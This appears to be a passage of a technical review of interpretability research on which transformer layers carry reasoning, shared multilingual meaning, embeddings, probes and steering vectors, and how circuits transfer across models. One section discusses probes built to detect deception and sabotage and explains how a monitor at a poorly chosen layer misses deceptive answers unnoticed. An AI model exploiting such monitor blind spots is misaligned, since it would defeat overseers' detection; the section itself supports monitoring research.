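The abstract of Song and colleagues' paper says that reasoning "relies heavily on deeper layers", and its conclusion calls the middle-to-deep layers essential for reasoning and generation. The results on Llama fit this poorly. Removing shallow and middle layers did the most damage on GSM8K, with losses of 0.6 or more, in both Llama 3.1 8B and a version that DeepSeek had distilled (trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model). The paper describes the deeper layers in these two models as stabilising the result.

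It lists Llama 3.1 8B among the models that depend on middle and deep layers in one experiment on GSM8K, but in another, with a different prompt, the same model depends on shallow and middle layers.

Song and colleagues also moved weights between the original Llama and the distilled version. When they put the original's attention output weights into the distilled model one layer at a time, accuracy fell by up to 0.06 for early and middle layers and stayed fairly stable for later ones. When they replaced these weights cumulatively, changing just the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 0.4. So the gains from distillation seem to depend least on the late layers.

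Song and colleagues conclude that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly across the layers. But Nepal and colleagues also tested a distilled Llama 3.1 8B, along with instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained versions, and found that the critical layers stayed largely the same in all of them. Song and colleagues' broader conclusion, that a layer's importance depends on the task, the scoring and the model, has much better support than their statement about reasoning.

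### Evidence for the middle layers

Other recent work points to the middle layers. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, using word sequences that follow the same pattern in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". A classifier trained to recognise patterns in one vocabulary worked best on the other vocabulary when it read the outputs of middle layers.

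They also skipped single layers while the models solved GSM8K problems. Skipping a middle layer changed later layers' outputs the most, even when they skipped it only while the model read the prompt. This measure is biased against late layers, which have few layers after them to affect. A test on Gemma 3 12B avoids this bias by measuring accuracy. Removing the attention heads that the researchers had identified as combining information, most of them in middle layers, reduced accuracy more than removing random heads.

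Different kinds of step in a written chain of thought also seem easiest to tell apart in the middle layers. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found this when comparing activations for steps such as setting up a problem, breaking down a goal and drawing a deduction. Differences in wording or position did not explain the result. This shows where the type of step is readable, but the model may carry out the step in other layers.

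### Sixteen models and 24 benchmarks

The broadest comparison of knowledge and reasoning does not directly test whether the later layers do the reasoning. Wang and colleagues scored 16 models on 24 benchmarks, but they measured layer-by-layer activity for all 24 in only one model, Qwen2.5 7B. They trained probes on three models and four benchmarks. They did not remove or patch any layers, and they explicitly make no causal claim.

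Wang and colleagues measured how many activations were close to zero in the lowest layers and found no significant difference between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. The measure also depended heavily on how each prompt ended. After they added the same "Answer:" line to every prompt, the new ranking of benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.37 with the old one.

The probes, which were used to predict the correct option from a model's activations before it generated any text, gave a clearer result. On two knowledge benchmarks, their accuracy rose through the middle and late layers in all three models. On two reasoning benchmarks, it stayed close to the baseline in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. In Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from about layer 20 and peaked at 0.46 and 0.35, only 0.18 and 0.11 above the baseline.

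Before the models began to write, the answers to reasoning questions mostly did not become readable to a linear probe in the later layers. We might expect them to if those layers had done most of the reasoning by then, although a linear probe can miss information present in another form. Asking the models to reason in writing raised reasoning scores in 14 of the 16 models and knowledge scores in nine. Both results are compatible with much of the reasoning happening over many written tokens, but neither shows which layers do the reasoning.

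### Separate verdicts for the two ways of answering

The claim has weakened for answers produced in a single pass. In two-hop questions, the second result usually appears in a later layer than the first, including in Llama 3 models. But it appears around or before the middle layer, and with more hops the answer can become readable before the intermediate results. This evidence fits the narrower claim that later steps tend to come in later layers, but not the claim that reasoning happens in the later layers.

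The claim that later layers do the reasoning failed as a general rule for written-out reasoning. Qwen2.5 7B has a critical layer near the top, but the critical layers of Llama 3.1 8B are close to the middle, and one of Qwen3 8B's is near the bottom. Nearly all of this evidence comes from math problems and from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so it is still unknown which layers matter for other kinds of written reasoning or in much larger models.

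## Are the middle layers the most general, and the best place to probe and steer?

Several experiments on meaning and reasoning gave their clearest results in the middle layers, so researchers often treat those layers as the most general part of a model. They may mean that the middle layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages, that vectors from these layers are the best all-purpose input for other software, or that probes and steering vectors work best there.

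Experiments on newer models support the first claim well, but they don't support the popular version of it, in which a model "thinks in English" in its middle layers. The second claim is true by a small margin. The third is a reasonable first guess, but the best layer to probe can be anywhere from the lower third of the stack to the top.

### English words inside Llama 2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, works through English when neither the question nor the answer is English. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and ended with a fifth French word to translate, such as "fleur" (flower). They tested 139 single-token Chinese words that have single-token English equivalents. At every layer, they used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the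 Chinese word and its English equivalent.

When the 80-layer model translated into Chinese, its layers fell into three groups:

| Layers | Relative depth | What the logit lens shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Up to 50% | Probability spread almost evenly over the vocabulary |
| 41–70 | 51–88% | The English word leads |
| 71–80 | 89–100% | The Chinese word leads |

The English phase starts in the middle but lasts until close to the top. In this phase, most of each vector pointed in directions that the output matrix hardly uses, so the lens missed most of its content. Wendler and colleagues suggest that these layers hold concepts, and that the concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much English. They didn't conclude that the model first translates into English.

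### Shared meaning without English

A model could represent "flower" and "fleur" in the same way without that representation being English. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) distinguished shared representations from English ones by comparing models trained on different data. They ran 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations through four models. At each layer, they measured how much more similar the vectors were for a sentence and its translation than for two unrelated sentences.

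The difference was largest in the middle layers, not only in Llama 2 and Llama 3 but also in Baichuan 2, whose main training language is Chinese, and BLOOM, which has no dominant language.

Logit lens results, by contrast, differed for each kind of model. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, the English version of the next word led from about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32. In Baichuan 2, the middle layers favored Chinese even when the text was English. In BLOOM, no language clearly led, and the top tokens were mostly symbols. BLOOM therefore seems to share meaning across languages without using one as an intermediary, but the lens is known to work badly on BLOOM and could have missed one.

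Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the idea with activation patching. One prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

| Layer patched (of 32) | What the model then writes |
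|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had changed |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the patch changes the language but not the concept, so the model must be able to handle the two separately.

They then averaged the vectors for "book" over prompts in several languages and replaced the vectors for "lemon" with the average. The model translated the averaged concept better than a concept taken from a single language. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been a useless blend. The average still worked when they inserted it only from layer 15 upward, so the form shared across languages is present by about the middle of the stack. The results also held in six other models, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B.

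In a more recent patching study, *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) add detail about the order of events. They collected sentences that Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, translates well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the last token's vector from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they copied it from a good run on a different sentence.

At layers 15 and 16, patching in a vector from a run that translated into English made the model switch to English, and a vector from the wrong sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence. Content began to matter at layer 17, exactly halfway up, where the vector from the right sentence improved translations and the vector from the wrong one made them worse. The model settled on a particular non-English language only at layer 24. The order was the same in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though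 at different depths.

Qian and Scherrer found the same starting point for content in a reading test with four answer options. Patching in a vector from a run in a language the model understood gave an accuracy of 0.22 at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer 17. The averaging experiment is better evidence of shared meaning. This jump isn't strong evidence, because by layer 17 the vector may hold little more than the letter of the right answer, which is the same in every language.

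The two patching studies also differ on whether the language or the concept is determined first. In Llama 2, the language was set to Italian before the concept was determined, while in Gemma 3 a specific non-English language came well after the content. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that also found the concept first, so the order may depend on the task.

### How much of the English comes from the lens

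The evidence that newer models pass through English comes largely from the logit lens. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) had four models write sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Of the four, Gemma 2 had the least multilingual training and Aya 23 the most. English equivalents appeared far more often for nouns and verbs than for words like "the" or "of".

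Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, found something similar in the smaller Aya 23 8B. When it translated from English into Chinese, several languages became readable in layers 20–27 of 32, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English was still the strongest. In a Llama 2 model adapted to Chinese, by contrast, Chinese dominated most layers.

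Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, then read the same vectors with the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a third method that does not use the output matrix, across up to 12 models and 27 languages. The third method describes the typical vectors for each language at each layer and checks which language's cluster a new vector falls into.

The logit lens assigned the most probability to English, while the other two methods favoured the languages in the prompt. In Llama 3.1, for example, the logit lens still showed a strong English signal between 50% and 75% of the way through the model, where the cluster method already favoured the prompt's language.

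This doesn't show that the logit lens is wrong and the other methods are right. Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided the tuned lens because a lens trained to match the final output would tend to hide any intermediate step in English. The cluster method has a different limitation, since a vector can lie in the French cluster and still represent its meaning in a form that all languages share. But the claim about English is much weaker than it first seemed, because it depends on the choice of readout.

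Steering experiments don't rely on the lens, but their results are mixed. Schut and colleagues added vectors for a topic, such as animals, while the models wrote in languages other than English. Vectors built from English sentences worked better than vectors built from sentences in the language of the text. Wu and colleagues changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text, and found that the English vector worked about as well as the one from the text's own language. Both results require the languages to share some representations, but only the first suggests that the models favor English.

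The claim that middle layers represent meaning in a shared form held up in new models, and causal evidence supports it. Support weakened for the claim that this shared form is English. That claim fits models trained mostly on English, and the size of the effect depends on the readout.

### Python, Java and Go

Something similar may be true of programming languages. *Beyond Syntax* (North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo) looked for attention heads that link a variable to its declared type, such as "int" for a whole number. In Llama 2 7B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J, it found single heads that did this for Python, Java and Go, although declaration syntax differs among the three languages. A probe trained to read the type in one language identified it in the others with accuracies of 0.72 to 1.00.

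They conclude that this shared machinery is in the middle layers. But they read the residual stream only after the heads they had already found, and didn't compare it across all layers, so the evidence that the machinery is shared is much stronger than the evidence that it is in the middle layers.

After they switched off these heads, the probe trained on Python scored poorly on Python code (0.30 to 0.55), while the Java probe still scored well on Java (0.85 to 0.98). They speculate that the models might convert all code into something like Python. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found no single language that filled this role in three code models. The languages that best connected one programming language to another differed from those that best connected English to code.

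English may play a part here too. Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2 at the commas inside Python lists, where the next token is usually another item. In the middle layers, the word "and" was more prominent than the item. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) also used the logit lens to compare English with programming languages, so its results may have the same bias towards English.

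### Are middle layers better than the last one?

Developers often use a language model to turn text into vectors, for instance to sort messages or find similar documents. They usually take the vectors from the last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer on 32 such tasks, with models that included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average gain was between 2 and 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

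They connect this to compression. For the token vectors of one text, let λᵢ measure how much of their total size lies along the i-th of a set of independent directions. Their main measure is then:

```
pᵢ      = λᵢ / Σ λ
entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ
```

Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of the directions in use. If eight directions share the total equally, the count is 8. If one direction has 93% and seven others have 1% each, the count is about 1.5.

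In Pythia, this entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the top. The dip was deeper in larger models, up to 1 billion parameters. Skean and colleagues suggest that the middle layers discard noise while keeping what matters, which would make their vectors more useful.

There are reasons to doubt that explanation. Skean and colleagues report that intermediate layers did better in every architecture, even though entropy stayed high throughout BERT and was fairly flat across Mamba's layers. The dip in entropy may also come from the few extreme activations that Li and Subramani found in Pythia, which can dominate the measure without any loss of information. Consistent with this, Skean and colleagues saw only mild compression in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, but a marked drop once those outputs were added to the residual stream. Li and Subramani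 also found no such sharp dip in Llama, Gemma or OLMo 2.

A larger test on newer models found much smaller gains. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained more than 54,000 probes on nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. The probes had to classify texts in 24 tasks that together covered 31 languages. The best depth was about 70% in the Qwen3 models and about 50% in the others. These are the results for four of the nine models, with gains in percentage points:

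| Model | Accuracy at the last layer | Residual stream at 60% depth | Feed-forward block's input at 60% depth | Best of all places tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

Reading the residual stream at 60% of the depth instead of at the last layer gained about half a point on average across all nine models. Reading the normalised input to the feed-forward block at that same depth gained 2.4 points. Comparing only layers can therefore miss the larger effect of choosing which vector to read.

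The type of task may explain part of the difference from the earlier study. Odonnat and colleagues trained a classifier for every task, and a classifier can learn to ignore unhelpful directions in the last layer. Of the 32 tasks Skean and colleagues used, 22 were not classification tasks of this kind. Those tasks depend mostly on comparing the vectors directly, so a badly arranged last layer would hurt performance more.

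Another factor may be the data, since results from image models suggest that intermediate layers help most when the data differ from what the model was trained on. Skean and colleagues found that accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in four of five image models. The exception predicts the next patch of an image, much as GPT-2 predicts the next token. Odonnat and colleagues tested 15 image models and found that the best place was most often in the last layer, but the best layer moved earlier when they corrupted the test images more heavily.

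The claim that middle layers give the best general-purpose vectors has weakened for language models. Some intermediate layer usually beats the last one, but it is often somewhat later than the middle, and in newer models its advantage is small for trained classifiers.

### The layers researchers choose

Researchers who build a probe for deception or a steering vector have to choose a layer. They can compare many layers (a sweep) or rely on the rule that the middle is best.

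*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the layer, the training data, the tokens read and the pair of instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive. It compared three layers on validation data and then used the lowest of them. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which built probes to detect sabotage and deception, fixed six depths in advance and read all of them. The table puts these choices beside those of other recent studies:

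| Study | Models | Purpose | Relative depth | How the layer was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* | Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | Probe for deception | 48% (layer 20) | Small sweep: layers 20, 25 and 31 |
| *Telling FIBS* | Same fractions for any model | Probe for sabotage and deception | 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% | Assumed |
| *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* | A Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma | Probe for truthfulness, sentiment and facts | Nearly flat from 38% upward | Sweep |
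| *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* | Five models with 16 to 32 layers | Probe for answer quality | 56–70% | Sweep |
| *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* | Three multimedia models | Probe | 29%, 81% and 100% | Sweep |
| *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* | The same three | Steering | 48–74% | Sweep |
| *TrustMI* | Three models | Steering | About 40% (layer 13) | Assumed |

The sweeps support the rule better for steering than for probes. The best steering layers were all in the middle or somewhat above it, while the best probe layers were spread across most of the stack. The layer *TrustMI* assumes is lower than any of the best layers in the steering sweep, though that sweep used other models and properties.

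Steering can also work in much higher layers. Wu and colleagues gave Llama models sums such as "4=1+" and added a vector meant to change the next number from 3 to 2. At best, in 90% or more of cases, the model wrote the smaller number and then corrected the sum by adding 1, giving "4=1+2+1". They added the vector at layer 25 in Llama 3 and layer 30 in Llama 2, which is 78% and 94% of the way up if these were the 32-layer versions they used elsewhere.

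For some properties, the choice of layer makes little difference. In Gemma 2 9B, the layer explained only 2.7% of the variation in how well the deception probes worked, while the pair of instructions explained 70.6%. But the three layers tested were all between 48% and 74% of the way up, so the comparison doesn't cover the earliest layers or the last few. Neighbouring middle layers largely share a format, so a probe one or two layers away from the best one should work nearly as well.

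The working rule has therefore weakened to something like "start between 40% and 75% of the model's depth and check". This is weaker than what many papers assume, and the evidence for it is limited, because the table covers few studies, none of which steered a personality trait.

### Picking the winner on the test set

A sweep across layers can also mislead. Suppose a probe on any of a model's 32 layers would be right 80% of the time. With 200 test questions, chance moves each measured accuracy by about 2.8 points in either direction. If the 32 measurements were independent, the highest would be about 86% on average. Reporting this figure would overstate the probe's accuracy by about 6 points, and the layer identified as best would be no better than the others.

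Real layers are not independent, because they are tested on the same questions and each passes most of its information to the next. But even if they behaved like only eight independent layers, the best-scoring layer would still appear about 4 points better than it is.

The usual remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and measure accuracy on another. Odonnat and colleagues instead chose their best places using the test results, and they say the resulting gains are upper bounds. The gains over the last layer also can't be negative, because the last layer is one of the candidates. A fixed depth can do worse than the last layer, as the residual stream at 60% depth did in one of the nine models, though the feed-forward block's input at that depth did better in all nine. These results aren't a fully independent test, since 60% was the average best depth in those same models.

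The same caution applies to the finding that some intermediate layer beats the last on nearly every task. With dozens of layers to choose from, one will often beat the last by luck. Luck can't plausibly explain an average gain of 16 points, but it could explain part of a 2-point gain.

### What a badly placed probe misses

Developers can use probes to monitor a model's activations while it works and raise an alarm if the activations look deceptive. A probe on the wrong layer misses some deceptive cases, and even a small loss on the usual measure of probe performance can mean many missed cases.

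Truthfulness scores varied by up to 0.04 in AUROC even across the flat part of the curve. Suppose that a monitor's scores for honest and deceptive answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that its threshold gives false alarms on 1% of honest answers. The monitor would catch 50% of deceptive answers at a layer with an AUROC of 0.95, but 33% at a layer with an AUROC of 0.91.

The failure is also hard to notice, because a probe at an unsuitable layer gives deceptive answers the same low scores that operators expect from an honest model. If operators chose the layer using the test set, they will also be overconfident in the result. A layer chosen because steering worked well there may be a poor one to probe.

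Reading several depths at once, as *Telling FIBS* does, is a simple precaution. In a 32-layer model, its depth fractions correspond to layers 10, 13, 18, 21, 26 and 29, so it may catch a signal that is readable only in the earlier layers or only in the later ones. It doesn't protect against a badly chosen training set, which was a much larger risk than the choice of layer in Gemma 2 9B, if the training set includes the instructions used to produce honest and deceptive examples.

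## Do layer positions found in toy models and circuits carry over to larger and differently built models?

Developers choosing a layer in a new model usually start from results on an older or smaller one. The most detailed results come from circuits in small language models and from toy models with two or three layers, where researchers can work out what almost every part does. But a two-layer model has no middle layers, so a position in it doesn't translate directly to a position in an 80-layer model.

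Results from toy models and circuits usually combine a claim about location (this head is in layer 2) with a claim about order (this head can work only after another head has acted). In larger models, the claims about order have held up much better than the claims about location.

### How two layers repeat a sequence

The best-studied example is the induction head, which helps a model continue text that repeats. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, a two-layer model with attention blocks but no feed-forward blocks can predict "Dursley" in three steps:

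1. In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from every position to the token just before it. At "Dursley", it adds to the stream the information that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. In layer 2, the induction head compares the current token, the second "Mrs", with what the first head wrote at each earlier position. The match is at "Dursley", so most of the head's attention goes there.
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" from that position, which raises its score as the next token.

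The same two heads work on random tokens. After "7 3 9 4 7", they predict 3, although nothing in training linked 7 with 3. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses repeated random sequences to test for induction heads. A head counts as one if it attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raises the score of the token it attends to.

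One layer isn't enough because a head's attention weight depends only on the vectors at two positions. In the first layer, the vector at "Dursley" contains nothing about the word before it. A head at the second "Mrs" could match the first "Mrs", but then it would copy "Mrs" instead of "Dursley". *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do this task.

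That limit depends on the standard design. Olsson and colleagues also trained models with a small change to the keys, the vectors that a head compares with the current token. Each head could learn to mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

```
new keyⱼ = σ(α) · keyⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · keyⱼ₋₁
```

Here α is a learned number and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text, an improvement ordinary one-layer models never showed, and two-layer models improved earlier in training. So induction doesn't strictly need two layers. Information about the previous token has to reach a position before a head can match on it, and in the standard design, moving it there takes a layer.

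The number of layers needed is also uncertain for harder versions of the task, where the match has to cover several preceding tokens. Earlier theoretical work showed that three layers with one head each are enough for a match of any length, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough.

### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in all the standard models with more than one layer, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same short period, the models became much better at using earlier text, measured as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of information) and then stayed there, whatever the model's size.

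In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all of this benefit. Olsson and colleagues didn't run the same test on their largest models, so their evidence there is mainly that the two changes happened together. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds some causal evidence from newer models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5 1.5B. The models had to learn artificial sequences from the prompt. With all their induction heads zeroed, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference.

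Neither way of translating the toy model's location works. Its induction head is in layer 2, which is also the top of the stack. The larger models have induction heads at many depths:

| Model | Layers | Examples of induction heads | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer toy model | 2 | Layer 2 | 100% |
| Largest model in Olsson and colleagues | 40 | Layers 7 and 21 | 18% and 53% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Layer 21 | 44% |
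| GPT-J | 28 | Layers 8, 12 and 24 | 29%, 43% and 86% |

Tom Lieberum gave the GPT-2 XL example in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. The GPT-J heads come from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which measured where they attend on repeated random tokens. The head at layer 24 had the weakest induction pattern of the three. In the 40-layer model, the head at layer 7 also helped with translation, and the one at layer 21 mostly copied text literally.

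These are selected examples, so they show only how widely such heads can spread. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that most of the strongest 2% of induction heads in 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models were in early-to-middle layers. The strongest induction heads therefore do have loosely similar relative locations in these language models, but nobody could have predicted those locations from the toy model.

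The mechanism can vary too. GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream, and Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second method there that uses it. An earlier head at the second "Mrs" finds the first one and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to "Dursley". Models that don't add positions to the residual stream can't use this method. Like the first method, it needs one head to act before another, so that order carried over to GPT-2.

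### The same heads can matter less in a larger model

Yin and Steinhardt also tested the common assumption that induction heads let a model learn a task from examples in the prompt. Using prompts with ten worked examples and a question, they compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact description of the task. Adding that description to a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled, making them useless, can still make the model do the task.

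In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy no more than removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads were kept. Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had a similar effect, so studying only that model would have led to overestimating the role of induction heads in larger ones.

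This doesn't contradict Olsson and colleagues, who measured how loss falls over a long text. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. Researchers have used "in-context learning" to describe two different abilities, learning a task from ten examples and predicting the 500th token of a document.

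The function-vector heads were in slightly deeper layers than the induction heads, but many had been induction heads earlier in training. Heads can't move between layers, so the function performed at those locations changed.

### Circuits across training and model size

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for such changes throughout the training of Pythia models. Their main example was a circuit that researchers had first described in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". In Pythia, the circuit has three steps:

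1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. A second group uses this to turn attention away from "John".
3. A third group attends to "Mary" and copies it, while other heads lower the score of "John".

For each step, the researchers removed the expected connections and compared the damage with the damage from removing every connection that could have played the same part. The expected connections generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70% in the last step. These shares stayed fairly stable through training and were high in all the models tested, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

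The individual heads were less stable. In the 12-layer Pythia 160M, one head began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a series such as "11, 12", was about halfway up the stack. It also lost its function near the end of training, and a head in the last layer took over. Successor heads support a different task, completing a range of years. The model's performance on that task didn't fall, but Tigges and colleagues didn't check the whole algorithm for it.

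The successor head was in a middle layer before the switch and in the last layer of the finished model, so researchers who examined the model at these two points would have correctly reported different layers.

Some details of the circuit changed. The smallest of these models didn't use the heads that detect duplicate tokens, while the larger ones did. The heads that lower the score of a repeated name worked against the right answer in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues studied only one model family and tasks simple enough for small models, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

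### Identical models with different random starts

An easier test for location is to retrain the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. If a head's layer varies even then, the head is unlikely to be in the same place in another model family.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads between copies of the same model, using 26 variants of a GPT-like design with 2 to 12 layers. They trained 50 copies of most variants and 5 of the 12-layer ones, then matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. First and last layers were generally more stable than middle ones. In one 8-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5.

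When heads were allowed to match heads in any layer, most still matched one at about the same depth, though the matches for middle-layer heads spread more into neighbouring layers. This is good evidence that heads keep their location across models of the same design. It also fits the earlier finding that layers of two Qwen models matched best at equal relative depth. But finding a particular head is still a problem, because in deeper layers the unstable heads tended to be more important to the model than the stable heads beside them.

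The comparison covers only where heads attend, and two heads with the same attention pattern may copy different information. Heads were considerably more stable when models were trained with a form of weight decay, and looked less stable when tested on longer prompts. The residual stream varied much less between copies than the heads did, which may be why a probe on the stream works at similar depths even when the heads differ.

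In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) ran a similar test on previous-token heads, the first half of the induction mechanism. He used nine random starts for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads nearly always appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based on training time explained 95% of the variation in the strongest such head across all the models. The layers where these heads appeared varied considerably more, especially between models of different sizes.

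Trott argues that researchers should state which kind of similarity they expect between models. Attention heads in two models may have the same function, position, timing in training, relation to other heads, or arrangement of weights, and evidence of one similarity doesn't establish another.

*PolyPythias* (2025), which compares ten training runs at each of five model sizes, reports that performance and internal representations were largely stable across random starts, with some exceptions. But *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the starting weights determine which of several competing induction circuits a small attention-only model learns. The boundaries between outcomes were sharp, so a small change in the starting weights could produce a different circuit. The paper's theory covers artificial tasks,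 and it's unclear how often outcomes are divided this sharply in large models.

### What toy models predict about multi-step reasoning

Induction is a single lookup in the text. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested the order of its two steps by intervening on a two-layer model trained to 99.99% accuracy on a task of this kind. Removing the layer-1 heads' direct contribution to the output, while keeping layer 2's attention patterns and value vectors (the information it copies) unchanged, lowered accuracy only to 99.98%. The layer-1 heads therefore mattered almost entirely through their effect on layer 2, though earlier in training they had also contributed directly.

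Chaining lookups is a simple form of reasoning without written steps. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) uses the sequence "b a e b c a b e b d e a". The last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so the answer after one hop is "b". The "b" before that one is followed by "c", so the answer after two hops is "c".

A transformer processes all positions at once, so each hop doesn't need its own layer. While the final "a" finds its "b", that "b" can find its own "c". In the next layer, the final position can read this result, which completes two hops. If every position does the same, one more layer gives four hops and another gives eight. This doubling is why the paper's title refers to "logarithmic depth". A chain of eight lookups could need only three more layers than a single lookup.

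This predicts two patterns in large models. Later hops may need very little extra depth when all the facts are in the prompt, but doubling doesn't work the same way when the model has to recall the facts from its weights. In the question about the capital of Pelé's birth country, "Brazil" doesn't appear in the prompt, so no position can look up its capital until the model has identified the country.

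Biran and colleagues' two-hop results match the second prediction because, on average, the intermediate entity became readable in earlier layers than the answer. But the toy models don't predict how deep in the network the answer appears, or whether a large model uses the two-step route.

### Late layers in protein models

All these comparisons are between models of similar design. To see how design affects the layers, Siji and colleagues studied 26 protein models from seven families. These models process chains of amino acids much as a language model processes words. Some predict the next amino acid, some fill in hidden ones as BERT does, and others use diffusion.

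The researchers skipped one layer at some positions and measured how much this changed later layers at other positions. In most model families, skipping a late layer had the least effect, as in Llama 3.1 70B. In the ESM2 family, which fills in hidden amino acids, the pattern was stronger in larger models. In the largest, with 15 billion parameters, many layers in the second half had little effect on later ones. Late layers can therefore have little effect even in a model that isn't trained on language or to predict the next word. This also suggests that training to fill in blanks doesn't by itself explain why BERT-large depends so heavily on its late layers.

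Training objective may still matter. All the families that fill in blanks or use diffusion had a second group of weak layers near the bottom, which the next-token models lacked. Some of this difference could come from the test, which wasn't quite the same for both groups. In next-token models, the researchers skipped a layer at earlier positions and measured the effect at later ones, while in the others they chose the positions at random.

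ESM3 was the main exception, because its weakest layers were mostly the earliest. Siji and colleagues also used each layer's output to predict the effects of mutations, and compared the predictions with 217 sets of laboratory measurements. In most of the larger models, the predictions improved mainly in the early and middle layers. In ESM3, they hardly improved over the first 60% of its layers and improved mostly after that.

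ESM3 was trained on the sequence, three-dimensional structure and function of proteins. When the researchers gave it a protein's sequence and, separately, the same protein's structure, its vectors for the two inputs were very similar through the first 60% of the layers and then diverged. They suggest that the early layers convert both kinds of input into a common form and that later layers do the main computation.

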